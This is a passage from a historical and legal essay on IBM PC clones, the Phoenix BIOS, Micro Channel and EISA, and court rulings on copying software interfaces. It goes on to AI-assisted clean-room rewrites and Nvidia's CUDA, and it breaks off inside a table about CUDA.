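Clones first sold well partly because IBM could not make enough computers. In 1983 some dealers were receiving 60 percent or less of the IBM machines they ordered, and customers who did not want to wait bought a compatible. Later, people bought compatibles because they were cheaper. In September 1985 *InfoWorld* listed seven with 256 kilobytes of memory, two disk drives and a monochrome monitor at prices from $1,495 to $2,320. The equivalent IBM PC cost $2,820, so buyers could save 18 to 47 percent.

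| Year | IBM | Compatibles | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | About 25% | About 25%, including partly compatible machines | Sales of personal computers priced from $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 1985 | About 30% | About 30% | The personal computer market |
| 1988 | 1 machine | 1.5 machines | Purchases of IBM PCs and clones |

The estimates come from different analysts and cover different markets, so small changes between them mean little. By the research firm Gartner's figures, IBM had 40 percent of 1988 sales of machines built to its own design, compared with roughly half in the earlier years. IBM had lost its majority but was still a very large seller.

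Individual clone makers often did badly. Kneale added up $73.5 million in recent losses at three of them, Eagle, TeleVideo and Columbia. Columbia had sold shares to the public at $11, and they fell to 50 cents. Kneale noted that IBM was cutting prices by 15 percent or more a year, advertising was expensive, and shops had little shelf space for another brand. These explanations are more convincing than Tech Monitor's later claim that IBM's lawyers drove most of the first generation into bankruptcy. Columbia lost $28.7 million in nine months with no known lawsuit from IBM over its code, while Corona, which IBM did sue, was still bringing out new models in 1985.

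New manufacturers replaced those that failed, so IBM did not regain its position. IBM also began to lose influence over how the PC developed. In 1985, without IBM's involvement, Lotus and Intel created a standard that let programs use more memory than the original design allowed. Other companies quickly adopted it.

### What a $290,000 licence did to IBM's bargaining power

IBM could in principle have governed the clone makers by licensing the BIOS to them on conditions. The price of the Phoenix BIOS shows how little IBM could have asked in return.

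Suppose IBM had offered its BIOS free to any manufacturer that agreed to report the name of every buyer. Keeping the records would cost the manufacturer money, and some customers would go elsewhere because they disliked being reported. A company planning to build 10,000 machines could avoid this by paying Phoenix $290,000, or $29 a machine, and would be better off doing so if IBM's condition cost it more than that. For a company planning to build 100,000 machines, the break-even cost would be $2.90 a machine.

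| Machines built | Phoenix licence, per machine | A private BIOS at $1 million, per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $290 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | $29 | $100 |
| 100,000 | $2.90 | $10 |

The biggest manufacturers would have been the least willing to accept conditions from IBM, although a rule has to cover them to cover most of the market. The licence for a compatible BIOS was a flat fee, so a manufacturer that had already paid it could put that BIOS in its next machine at no extra cost. It would then have had almost no reason to accept conditions on IBM's own version.

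The real limits would have been somewhat higher. A manufacturer that chose Phoenix also had to adapt the BIOS to its hardware, accept some risk that a popular program would fail, and trust that the insurance would cover a lawsuit. IBM's code carried no such risks, so some companies would have accepted a mild condition to get it. But Phoenix had a strong incentive to reduce this work and risk, and each manufacturer that used its BIOS successfully made the next one less nervous.

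IBM had more freedom to impose rules on its own customers. Many of them paid at least $500 extra for an IBM machine instead of buying a compatible, presumably because they valued the name, the service or the certainty that their programs would run. They might have accepted a burdensome rule for the same reasons. That loyalty weakened as clones improved, and by 1986 the *New York Times* advised readers that a reliable compatible with a good warranty left little reason to pay for the IBM name.

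IBM refused to license the BIOS during these years. Bradley traces the refusal to IBM's mainframe business, where the company would not license its main operating system either. In hindsight, he thinks licensing the BIOS and the PC's design would have helped IBM keep a place beside Intel and Microsoft, though he doubts it would have changed the outcome much.

### Why a copy for sale mattered more than Compaq's

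Compaq proved that a company could write a compatible BIOS and build a business on it. But it kept its BIOS for its own computers and had no reason to help cheaper competitors. Its success gave customers one more supplier, which aimed to beat IBM on quality rather than price. IBM could also negotiate with a single competitor. The two companies exchanged patent rights, and in 1988 IBM offered Compaq privileged access to the design IBM hoped would replace the original PC.

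Phoenix earned money only when other companies built PCs, so it wanted as many manufacturers as possible. Hewlett-Packard, Tandy and AT&T were among its early customers. A company that could assemble circuit boards no longer needed its own clean room, its own lawyers or a year of programming to enter the market. Alan Painter, a Phoenix sales representative quoted in Kaypro Journal's *PC BIOS*, even dated the creation of the compatible market to this moment.

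The sales figures do not support him. Compatibles already had about a quarter of the market in 1983, before Phoenix had a BIOS to sell, and their share was still about equal to IBM's in 1985. Phoenix made it easier to enter the market and to keep up with IBM afterwards. Its first BIOS arrived 33 months after the IBM PC, but it had a BIOS compatible with IBM's faster PC AT ready six months after that model was announced in August 1984. By April 1985, Kneale expected more than a dozen manufacturers to produce AT clones. If each had made its own private copy of the BIOS, each would have had to repeat the work whenever IBM changed its design.

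Phoenix did not replace IBM as a chokepoint. Like IBM, it defended its copyright, and Tech Monitor reported that it won an injunction against a Toronto company that was copying its BIOS. But American Megatrends and Award soon sold compatible BIOSes too, so a manufacturer that disliked Phoenix's terms could go to them. IBM eventually offered to license its own BIOS to anyone and, according to Tech Monitor, hired Phoenix to sell it.

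## Micro Channel: IBM's attempt to regain control with a part others could not freely copy

By 1986 a manufacturer could buy a compatible BIOS from Phoenix, but IBM still decided when the PC design moved to a new processor. Compaq ended that on 9 September 1986 with the Deskpro 386, the first personal computer to use Intel's 80386 chip. According to The Digital Antiquarian's history *IBM's New Flavor*, Compaq went ahead after hearing that IBM had no immediate plans for a 386 machine. The Deskpro was the first compatible more powerful than every PC in IBM's own range, and IBM took seven months to announce a 386 model. Business customers were starting to talk about "the Intel standard" or "the MS-DOS standard" without mentioning IBM.

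In April 1987 IBM announced the Personal System/2, or PS/2, a new line of PCs. Three of the first four models had a new expansion slot called Micro Channel, which IBM protected with patents. Copying a part in a clean room is no defence against a patent, so Micro Channel gives some idea of what might have happened if IBM's competitors had not been able to copy the BIOS freely. The comparison is imperfect, because by 1987 those competitors had already sold millions of machines with the old slots.

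### What Micro Channel improved

A bus is the set of shared connections through which a computer's processor and memory exchange data with its expansion cards. The cards might add a disk controller, a network connection or a better display.

The original PC's bus moved 8 bits at a time. IBM widened it to 16 bits for the PC AT in 1984, and most older cards still worked in the new slots. The 386 could handle 32 bits at once, but Compaq kept the AT's slots, so the Deskpro 386 had to send a 32-bit number to a card in two pieces.

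Micro Channel could move four bytes (32 bits) ten million times a second, for a peak of 40 megabytes a second. It also made cards easier to install. On the AT, owners often had to set switches or jumpers by hand to stop two cards from using the same resources. A Micro Channel card carried an identifying number, which the computer used to configure the card from a floppy disk.

AT cards did not fit Micro Channel slots. The PS/2 still ran existing programs, so IBM had kept the interface that programs used and changed the one that cards used. The Digital Antiquarian describes this as deliberate, because IBM needed the PC's software to attract corporate buyers but wanted hardware that its competitors could not freely copy. IBM denied this and said it had developed the bus for technical reasons. The AT bus had faults, including poor electrical grounding. But competitors later designed a 32-bit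 bus that accepted AT cards and was nearly as fast as Micro Channel, so the faults didn't force IBM to abandon compatibility.

### The price of a licence

For about a year IBM did not make clear whether it would license Micro Channel. By May 1988 it was asking for up to 5 percent of sales for use of its PS/2 patents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Will Pursue Back Fees for 'Clones' of PCs* (1988). It also wanted money from companies that had used its older patents without a licence. Tech Monitor put this at up to 1 percent of the value of each machine sold before 1 April 1988 and up to 5 percent afterwards.

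The Taiwanese manufacturer Mitac was among the companies that settled. Tech Monitor reported that Mitac agreed to pay 1 percent of its past sales, then 3 percent on current products sold in the United States and 2 percent on those sold elsewhere.

The market research firm Dataquest estimated that makers of compatibles had sold 14.4 million PCs for $33 billion by the end of 1987, or about $2,300 each. At that price, the royalties would have been as follows.

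| Machine | Royalty rate | Royalty on $2,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, sold before 1 April 1988 | Up to 1% | Up to $23 |
| Older design, sold later | Up to 5% | Up to $115 |
| PS/2 compatible | Up to 5% | Up to $115 |
| Mitac's current models, United States | 3% | $69 |
| Mitac's current models, elsewhere | 2% | $46 |

Unlike the flat fee for the Phoenix BIOS, IBM's royalty did not cost less per machine as a company sold more of them. It most hurt the Korean and Taiwanese firms that sold cheap machines at very thin margins. Analysts expected Compaq and Tandy to suffer less because they had exchanged patent rights with IBM. Compaq's chief executive, Rod Canion, still said his company had been setting money aside, and he called IBM's figures out of line.

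The older patents were a serious threat. Slater (1988), in *IBM's PC and AT patents (long)*, identified nine that covered the PC and AT designs and suspected that every compatible infringed several. One covered the PC's keyboard connection, and another seemed to cover any display circuit with both text and graphics modes. IBM had applied for three of the nine on 12 August 1981, the day it announced the PC, but the first did not take effect until October 1983, seven months after Compaq began shipping computers. Bradley mentioned IBM's antitrust worries, and Slater thought IBM had also held back because the smaller manufacturers were not worth the trouble.

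IBM now used its new patents to collect on the old ones. It would not discuss a PS/2 licence with a company until that company had settled IBM's patent claims on its earlier machines. Withholding the licence put pressure only on companies that wanted to build PS/2 compatibles. IBM told the others that it would pursue them too, which in practice meant negotiating with or suing each one.

A licence from IBM did not include a working design. *Sugar's US bid holds key to PS/2 mystery* (Tebbutt) describes letters in which IBM insisted that it licensed patents and that there was no such thing as a licence for the Micro Channel. Manufacturers still had to develop their own circuits, and IBM hoped to stay ahead of them. In The New York Times' *Introducing the First PS2 Clones* (1988), an IBM engineer boasted that IBM would have improved Micro Channel by the time competitors had built something like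 it.

Tandy and Dell nevertheless announced Micro Channel computers in April 1988, a year after IBM announced its own. Compaq also built prototypes. Competent engineers could evidently reproduce the bus, so IBM's protection was mostly legal. But few customers wanted the copies, and Tandy's chief said he was surprised that anybody would want one. InfoWorld (1988) found that corporate buyers who had doubts about the PS/2 were seldom won over by the availability of a similar machine from a second company.

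### Nine competitors and a rival bus

Compaq decided to develop a 32-bit bus that accepted the old cards and to let its competitors use it. Phoenix had proposed something similar in 1986, but Compaq had refused to cooperate, and no manufacturer was big enough to change the standard alone. IBM's new bus and fees gave the manufacturers a reason to act together.

Compaq first took the plan to Bill Gates of Microsoft, who helped recruit Hewlett-Packard, according to Abort Retry Fail's *Compaq Computer Corporation*. Compaq then went to Intel, which would make the necessary chips. Edwards recounts that on 9 September 1988 the head of IBM's PC business called Canion and offered Compaq special access to IBM's new technology if it cancelled the announcement, but Canion refused.

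Four days later, nine companies presented the Extended Industry Standard Architecture, or EISA. They were AST Research, Compaq, Epson, Hewlett-Packard, NEC, Olivetti, Tandy, Wyse and Zenith. More than 50 others endorsed it. An EISA slot had two levels of contacts. An old card touched only the upper level, while a new card reached both and could use all 32 bits.

Tech Monitor reported that anyone could use EISA for a $2,500 administrative fee, although the nine founders kept control of the specification and had to agree on it unanimously. For a company building 10,000 machines, the fee came to 25 cents each. If those machines sold for $2,300, IBM's top rate for the PS/2 patents would have cost the company $115 each, or $1.15 million in total. But EISA did not settle IBM's claims under its older patents, which an EISA computer could still infringe.

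The new bus could transfer 33 megabytes a second, almost as fast as IBM's. A manager at AST, which had a stake in the comparison, told InfoWorld (1989) that the two were "virtually equal" and that most computers lacked memory fast enough to make full use of either.

### Why buyers stayed with the old slots

Micro Channel was already struggling a year before anyone could buy an EISA computer. By then, seventeen months after the PS/2's launch, 66 percent of the business computers sold each month had the old bus and 20 percent had Micro Channel, according to The Digital Antiquarian. Most of the rest were Apple Macintoshes.

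IBM reported sales of more than 2 million PS/2s by September 1988 and called the line its fastest-selling ever, but only about half of those machines had Micro Channel. On the day of the EISA announcement, IBM introduced another PS/2 that accepted AT cards. The Los Angeles Times' *Alliance of 60 Firms Announces Plans to Develop New System* (1988) quoted an analyst who took this as an admission that the incompatible design had been a mistake.

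In November 1983, *The Economist* predicted that IBM would soon be as much a prisoner of its standards as its competitors were. Once enough people owned IBM machines, the magazine argued, a sudden design change might get rid of some competitors but would drive away even more customers. Micro Channel had close to that effect. A company that relied on a particular network card had to buy a different one for a Micro Channel computer, often at nearly twice the price. If it bought a Compaq with a 386 processor instead, it could keep using the card it knew.

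Some informed observers still expected IBM to win. In June 1989, Dataquest's *PC Logic Chip Sets* forecast that the number of Micro Channel machines in use would rise from 1.8 million to 4.9 million by the end of 1990. It gave little weight to existing cards, because businesses usually handed down a computer with its cards still inside and so had few to reuse. That was reasonable, but a business could also save money and trouble by buying the same kind of card for all its machines. Dataquest was right that EISA would end up in a niche, mainly in servers, but Micro Channel did no better in the wider market. PCI, a bus sponsored by Intel, replaced both during the 1990s.

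IBM's patents could stop competitors from selling unlicensed Micro Channel machines, but buyers did not need Micro Channel while AT-style computers remained on sale. IBM had faced the opposite problem with the BIOS, which every compatible needed but IBM could not keep exclusive.

### How Microsoft and Intel gained control

In PRNewswire's *Personal Computer Industry Joins Together to Announce Extended Industry Standard Architecture* (1988), the nine manufacturers described the industry standard as having three parts: processors such as the Intel 80386, operating systems such as MS-DOS, and the bus. They did not mention IBM. They had taken control of the bus from IBM, but they still depended on Intel and Microsoft for the other two parts. They even had to wait for Intel's chips before they could build EISA machines.

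*Creative Destruction in the PC Industry* (Bresnahan, 2004) explains why Intel and Microsoft had helped IBM's competitors. Competition among PC makers lowered prices and increased sales, and nearly every computer needed a processor and an operating system. Intel and Microsoft therefore gained as much from a Compaq sale as from an IBM sale. Lotus, whose spreadsheet was a major reason to own a PC, had a similar interest. It had already helped move display standards away from IBM by supporting a graphics card from the start-up Hercules.

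No single manufacturer took IBM's place. Compaq, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and many others supplied machines that ran the same software. Microsoft's position was much harder to challenge. Bresnahan and colleagues point out that Microsoft waited until Windows had become the standard in the early 1990s before using the control that gave it. IBM had assumed with the PS/2 that it still had the power to dictate the standard.

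Microsoft then replaced Lotus and WordPerfect as the leading seller of spreadsheets and word processors. This removed two independent companies that might have supported a competing operating system, much as Lotus had supported hardware that departed from IBM's designs. A company building a rival to Windows would have had to make it run Windows programs or persuade their developers to write new versions, and either was a far larger job than writing an 8-kilobyte BIOS.

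The processor market opened somewhat more to competitors. AMD and Cyrix sold chips that ran the same programs as Intel's, and by the early 1990s AMD claimed to be shipping 386 processors at a rate of nearly 10 million a year. Intel responded much as IBM had, by demanding 1 percent of the price of computers that contained rival chips. But designing and manufacturing a compatible processor took much more money and expertise than developing a compatible BIOS, so Intel faced only a few competitors, compared with dozens for IBM.

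### Competing explanations of IBM's decline

Dataquest's figures show IBM's share of the PC market falling from 41 percent in 1985 to 30 percent in 1987. Another analyst estimated the 1985 share at about 30 percent, so the trend within Dataquest's series is more useful than the exact level. Micro Channel cannot account for much of this fall, because the PS/2 was on sale for only the last nine months of the period.

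Bresnahan and colleagues blame a conflict inside IBM. By 1984 the PC division had revenue of more than $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company if it were independent, but its success created problems for the rest of IBM. Retailers such as Sears were selling PCs to businesses that IBM's sales force regarded as its own customers, and the sales force earned no commission on those sales. When the PC AT had trouble with hard drives from its only supplier, managers elsewhere in IBM worried about the company's reputation for reliability, which helped it sell mainframes.

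Senior management gradually ended the division's independence. In 1983 its head stopped reporting directly to the chief executive, and in January 1985 another division took over sales through dealers. New PCs then went through IBM's usual rounds of internal consultation, which made them reliable but late and expensive. Managers of large systems liked Micro Channel because it would help PCs use data held on mainframes, something few PC buyers needed yet. In this account, IBM's loss of leadership was inevitable once the division was no longer independent.

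The timing supports part of this argument. IBM led the move to Intel's previous processor with the AT in 1984, but lost the lead to Compaq in 1986, after the reorganisation. Copying the BIOS cannot explain that change by itself, since competitors could write or buy a compatible BIOS in both years. But compatibles already had about a quarter of the market in 1983, when the PC division still had most of its freedom.

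The internal conflict also did so much damage only because customers could buy from other companies. IBM had long prospered by selling technically conservative, expensive mainframes because the design was largely its own, but PC buyers who disliked the same approach could buy a Compaq. Bresnahan and colleagues acknowledge that compatible machines let customers avoid waiting for IBM, so their explanation depends partly on the copying of the BIOS.

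IBM's record loss of about $8 billion in 1993 is weak evidence for either explanation, because by then smaller computers were also taking business from its mainframes. Bresnahan and colleagues concede that it is extremely difficult to judge what would have happened if the PC division had stayed independent. An independent division might well have released a 386 machine sooner and kept more of the market, but it still could not have imposed unwelcome terms on buyers who could get a compatible computer elsewhere. The copied BIOS therefore better explains why IBM lost control, while the internal conflict better explains how quickly it lost its technical lead.

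## What the courts let competitors copy

Compaq and Phoenix sold their BIOS substitutes without a court ruling that they could. Most of the US law on copying interfaces came later, from disputes over processors, games consoles and phones. US copyright protects how a programmer writes a program but not the idea, process or method of operation behind it. This is close to the distinction between implementation and interface, but the statute doesn't mention interfaces, so judges had to decide case by case how much a competitor could copy.

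### Apple v. Franklin (1983)

Franklin Computer sold a machine that ran Apple II programs. The company had copied 14 of Apple's operating system programs, some of them stored in ROM, and did not deny it. An Apple programmer had embedded his name in one of them, and Franklin's disk still contained it.

Franklin argued that copyright did not cover operating systems or code in a chip, because these were parts of a machine. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copyright protects a program regardless of its purpose or where it is stored. Franklin also said that its computers could not run all the Apple II's software unless it copied Apple's code. The court replied that compatibility was a commercial goal and did not affect whether the code was protected. Apple's code was protected if other code could do the same job.

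The court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether other code could do the same job, but the companies settled. The ruling therefore stopped competitors from duplicating a BIOS but left largely open whether a competitor could study one and write its own.

### NEC v. Intel (1989)

Intel's 8088, the IBM PC's processor, contained a program called microcode. When a programmer tells the chip to move a number from one register to another, the microcode carries out that command in perhaps five to ten smaller steps. The Japanese company NEC made processors that accepted the same commands as Intel's, and Intel accused it of copying the microcode. According to *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (1986), an earlier U.S. District Court ruling in the dispute, Intel did not claim that NEC had violated its rights by using the command set itself, so the companies were arguing only about the implementation.

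NEC already had a licence to Intel's patents. It argued that it needed no other permission because microcode was part of the hardware, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Judge Gray (1989), in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, rejected this and ruled that microcode was a program like any other. He accepted that some short sequences of microcode might involve almost no creativity, but said the same might be true of a few words taken from a poem. How much choice the job left NEC in writing its code was relevant only to whether NEC had infringed.

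NEC won on that second question with the help of a clean room, in which an engineer who had seen neither company's microcode wrote his own for the same hardware. Tech Monitor reported that NEC found his code very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. Gray concluded that the similarities came largely from hardware and compatibility requirements, and that NEC had not infringed. He also ruled that Intel had forfeited its copyright because some licensees had sold chips without a copyright notice.

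Phoenix had used a clean room to show where its code came from, whereas NEC used one as an experiment to show that an engineer with no access to Intel's code would still write something like it. NEC won even though it had not kept its own engineers in a clean room. Tech Monitor still took the ruling to mean that a maker of compatible chips would probably have to prove that its engineers had never seen the original, which was prudent advice.

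Some observers expected the decision to protect Intel for a long time. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* thought it very difficult to make one chip work like another without copying the microcode. Within a few years, AMD and Cyrix were selling Intel-compatible processors. In 1993, however, AMD disclosed that the team behind its supposedly clean-room 486 microcode had had access to Intel's 386 microcode.

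### Nintendo's lock-out chip

The BIOS protected IBM more or less by accident, whereas Nintendo designed a component to control who could sell games for its console. The Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) contained a chip running a program called 10NES, and every authorised cartridge contained a matching chip. The console would not run a cartridge without one.

Nintendo used a chip in its console to limit what its competitors could sell. According to Judge Rader (1992) in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc*, a game maker had to hand its games to Nintendo, which put them into cartridges and sold the cartridges back. The game maker could release only five new NES games a year, and for two years it could not offer any of them on another console or a home computer. A studio with eight finished games would have had to hold three back and keep the other five off rival consoles for two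 years.

Atari Games wanted to avoid these terms. The MIT Press Reader's *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death* notes that the original Atari had failed to stop Activision from selling unlicensed games for its console. Atari Games still took a Nintendo licence in December 1987. Early the next year, its lawyer obtained the 10NES source code from the US Copyright Office by falsely stating that Nintendo was suing Atari Games over it. Atari Games then wrote its own program, called Rabbit, and sold cartridges without Nintendo's permission.

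In September 1992 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld an order against Atari, but it also held that a company which lawfully owns a chip may copy the program inside to understand it. The court treated such copying as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Atari lost because it had obtained the source code dishonestly and because Rabbit resembled 10NES more than it needed to. Rabbit included equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had dropped from its own program in 1987. Atari said it added the extra code in case Nintendo changed later consoles, but the court called this speculation.

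Rader wrote that Atari was free to reproduce the idea or process behind 10NES, so copyright might have allowed a substitute that Atari had developed honestly. A patent might still have blocked it. Patent Arcade's *Atari v. Nintendo* reports that the trial court went on to rule for Nintendo on a patent claim in 1993.

Atari also accused Nintendo of misusing its copyright to control independent game makers. The trial judge was not persuaded, and the appeals court said Atari's dishonesty probably prevented it from raising the argument. The courts therefore did not settle whether a company may use copyright in this way.

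### Sega v. Accolade (1992) and Sony v. Connectix (2000)

Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. It considered a licence, but the terms would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games. Instead, Accolade's engineers converted the code in Sega's games into readable form and wrote a manual on what the console required. Its programmers then used the manual to write their own games.

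Forty days after the Nintendo decision, Judge Reinhardt (1992), in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, held for the Ninth Circuit that this kind of copying was fair use if the copyist had a legitimate reason for wanting to understand the program's unprotected parts and no other way to get at them. A newer version of the Genesis checked each game for a short piece of code. The court considered that code functional and contrasted it with 10NES, which Nintendo could have written in many ways. Sega and Accolade settled in 1993, and Accolade became a licensee, though it now had an alternative if it disliked Sega's terms.

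The case most like the PC's concerned the BIOS in Sony's PlayStation. Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, a program for playing PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Sony Computer Entm't, Inc. v. Connectix Corp*, Connectix copied Sony's BIOS several times while studying it, and a trial judge ordered the company to stop selling its product. Connectix had tried and failed to keep the engineers who studied the BIOS apart from those who wrote the substitute.

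The Ninth Circuit reversed the order. Connectix's finished product contained none of Sony's code, and the court declined to decide the case based on how many copies Connectix had made during development. The court also accepted that Sony might lose console sales, reasoning that copyright did not give Sony a monopoly on machines that play PlayStation games. The legal commentator Donahoe sees the decision as further extending what developers may copy to write compatible software.

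Connectix therefore did not need a clean room. But the trial judge's order had stopped sales of its Virtual Game Station for most of a year, and after Connectix won, Sony bought the rights to the product and discontinued it. If Connectix had licensed its BIOS to many manufacturers, as Phoenix did, Sony would have found it much harder to end the competition by buying the rights.

### Google v. Oracle (2021)

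Unlike Franklin, the competitors in the later cases had written new code to work with an existing interface. Google copied part of the interface itself, word for word. It took about 11,500 lines of "declaring code" from Java, a programming language Oracle had acquired, so that developers could use commands they already knew when writing for Android, Google's phone software. Declaring code names each ready-made routine and specifies what a program must supply to it. For a routine that picks the larger of two numbers, the declaring code sets out the name and the two inputs, while separate code compares the numbers. Google wrote its own code to carry out the routines.

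The Supreme Court ruled for Google by six votes to two. The copied lines made up 0.4 percent of the 2.86 million in the Java library, and programmers had spent years learning to use them. The majority thought that control of the lines would let Oracle restrict programmers' future creativity. In effect, the court treated programmers' existing skills as a reason to let a competitor use the interface.

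In Google v. Oracle, the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright covers declaring code, and held that Google's copying was fair use. A competitor that copies an interface this way therefore has a good but not guaranteed defence. The majority stressed that Google had used the code in a new setting, the smartphone. A company that copied an interface to sell a direct replacement, as the PC clone makers did, would have a weaker version of that argument. The case took more than ten years, and a small company could hardly have afforded to litigate for that long.

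### What a clean room does not cure

A clean room is no defence against patents, such as those NEC licensed from Intel and the one Nintendo used against Atari in 1993.

Trade secret law, unlike copyright, protects information as well as its wording. Suppose a chip company's secret is the order in which it tests its circuits. Copyright law would allow one engineer to describe that order and another to write new code from the description. But if the first engineer learned the order under a confidentiality agreement, the description would pass on the secret. The source of the information matters because studying a product bought in a shop is generally lawful.

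The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), a guide by trade secret lawyers, suggests having a monitor read everything that enters the clean room and return any specification that contains protected information. The guide also mentions UPI Semiconductor, which hired outside firms to design new products. A court still rejected the company's clean-room defence because it found evidence of contamination.

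Contracts can forbid study that copyright permits. In 2005 a US appeals court ruled against volunteers who had written a substitute for Battle.net, Blizzard's online gaming service. The volunteers had accepted the players' licence, which prohibited reverse engineering. Nvidia's licence for its CUDA software contains similar restrictions, and AI companies use contract terms to forbid distillation. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and IBM's BIOS listing was in a manual that anyone could buy.

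The volunteers also lost under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans the circumvention of technical controls on access to copyrighted work. The act has an exception for making independently written programs work together, but the court refused to apply it because the substitute also let people play unauthorised copies of the games. Manufacturers have not always succeeded in using the act to exclude competitors. In 2004 another appeals court lifted an order that the printer maker Lexmark had won against a supplier of chips for compatible toner cartridges. Still, a company facing a lock like Nintendo's today would have to comply with this act as well as copyright law.

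### The European Union

Competitors have firmer rights in the EU. World Programming, a British company, wrote software that ran programs written for the statistics package of SAS Institute, an American company. It had no access to SAS's source code. It bought copies of a low-cost learners' edition and observed how they behaved.

In 2012, in a case brought by the software company SAS, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the copyright directive on software does not protect what a program does, the programming language its users write in, or the format of its data files. A customer may also study a program in use to work out the ideas behind it, and a contract cannot remove that right. The directive separately permits decompiling a program when this is indispensable to making other software work with it. SAS could still protect its code and the text of its manuals.

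A US court, however, ruled against World Programming over the same product. It found that the company had broken the licence terms of the learners' edition and had obtained it by fraud, and ordered it to pay about $79 million. A competitor can therefore rely on a clear EU rule that favours copying a program's behaviour, but in the United States it may be held to any licence terms its engineers accepted.

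### When an AI writes the substitute

A clean room depends on an author who has not seen the original, but an AI model may have been trained on almost everything ever published. A 2026 dispute over chardet, a program that detects a text's character encoding, raised this problem. Chardet's licence, the LGPL, required anyone who released a modified version to keep the same licence. The program's maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had Anthropic's Claude rewrite it from scratch and released the result under a much more permissive licence.

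Blanchard wrote a design document, started with an empty project and told Claude not to look at the old code, according to Reed Smith's *Clean room coding in the age of AI*. The new version was less than 1.3 percent similar to any earlier one. In a complaint that Willison quotes, chardet's creator, Mark Pilgrim, objected that the maintainers had had ample exposure to the original code. Claude had probably seen it too, and the software news site LWN considered it certain that the model's training data included earlier versions.

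Most lawyers who discussed the case thought Blanchard had acted legally. The open-source specialist Richard Fontana saw no basis for requiring the old licence, since nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new code. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably right under copyright law. She also thinks an AI can help by acting as an intermediary between the person who writes the specification and the person who wants the new program, although no open-source developer can avoid all exposure to public code. The Sedona Conference is more cautious, saying that AI tools may reduce contamination in a clean room, provided that nobody trained them on the protected information.

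No court appears to have decided whether a model trained on the original program can count as a clean room. Under existing cases, the answer may matter less than it seems. An owner without direct evidence of copying generally has to show that the competitor had access to the original and that the two programs are substantially similar. A clean room lets the competitor rebut the claim of access. A company that uses a model trained on the original may have to concede access and show instead that the programs are not substantially similar, which Blanchard probably could.

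A BIOS would be a harder test, because even independently written versions look somewhat alike. If an AI-written BIOS matched IBM's in places, its maker could not credibly claim that the model had never seen IBM's listing, which has been in print since 1981. The maker would have to argue, as NEC did, that the hardware left little choice in how to write the code. A claim that the model never saw the original is stronger when that code has always been secret, because the model is less likely to have trained on it.

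The owner of an AI-written substitute may also have trouble protecting it. US copyright requires a human author, so code that a model produces with little human contribution may belong to nobody. Phoenix could go to court when a Toronto company copied its BIOS, but a company whose AI-written code was copied might have no claim, which would let the substitute spread faster.

AI has made this kind of work much quicker. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported in October that decomp.dev, a site for hobbyists who rebuild the source code of commercial games, was closing. Rebuilding a moderately sized game used to take several people years. The site's administrator said that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could speed this up considerably with the right guidance, and that people with an AI subscription were racing to release crude versions of games others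 were still working on. According to Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, the site removed its public index and stopped accepting new projects but continued to track existing ones.

These projects have a weaker legal case than chardet. The hobbyists want source code that produces the original game, whereas *Sega* and *Connectix* protected companies that copied a program to write a different one. Koebler also describes AI clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products, and small game developers who complain that their games were cloned by people who never looked at the code. Those clones are more like Phoenix's BIOS, though a clone that reproduces a game's artwork or characters can infringe copyright even if it shares no code.

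A competitor who copies quickly can win customers before a court intervenes, even when the owner has a good case. Nintendo sued Atari for infringement in November 1989 and obtained its order about 17 months later, in the spring of 1991. Phoenix produced a BIOS for IBM's PC AT in six months. If an AI can produce a usable substitute in weeks, customers may have relied on it for a year before a judge rules it illegal.

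### Where the rulings stop

Each of these decisions applies only within one country or, in the SAS case, the EU. When SAS tried to collect its American damages in Britain, the High Court in London refused in 2018 to enforce the judgment, partly because doing so would have undermined the right under EU law to study software. The court refused even though Britain is a close ally of the United States and has a similar legal system.

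An American company trying to stop a copy made and sold in China would have to rely on Chinese law and courts. China protects software copyright, as World Trade Organization membership requires, but its government wants to depend less on American chips. It has little reason to help enforce a right that the United States is using to keep technology from China. American courts could keep an infringing copy out of the US market, but Chinese buyers could still use it to avoid any conditions Washington had attached to the original.

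## CUDA: the software layer most like the BIOS

Programs reach Nvidia's accelerators through CUDA (Compute Unified Device Architecture), software that Nvidia announced in 2006 and gives away. Like the BIOS, CUDA sits between programs and hardware, so a rival chipmaker must either match it or persuade people to rewrite their programs. But CUDA is much bigger than the BIOS. *Examining the Source of Nvidia's Power in the AI Industry* (Kirkwood, 2025) quotes Nvidia's count of more than 300 libraries (collections of ready-made code), 3,500 applications and 48 million downloads. The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* reports that Amazon, which designs its own AI chips, described CUDA in internal documents as a major roadblock to their adoption.

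Nvidia had itself once lost a contest over an interface. Its first graphics chip, released in 1995, came with its own standard for game developers. Microsoft then put a competing standard, Direct3D, into PCs, and Nvidia adopted it when the company was close to bankruptcy. Kirkwood sees CUDA as a later attempt to own the standard that others build on. CUDA brought in little money at first. In 2012 three researchers used Nvidia chips and CUDA to train AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Much of the AI software written since depends on CUDA.

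### The layers of CUDA

A kernel is a small program that performs one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), on an accelerator. CUDA includes a language for writing kernels and the software needed to run them.

| Layer | What it does | What a rival can reproduce from public documents | What takes years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Lets programmers write a kernel and state how many copies run at once | Nearly all of it | Teaching programmers to use it |
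| Compiler | Turns the kernel into instructions for a particular chip | A compiler for the rival's own chip | Producing fast code for every kind of kernel |
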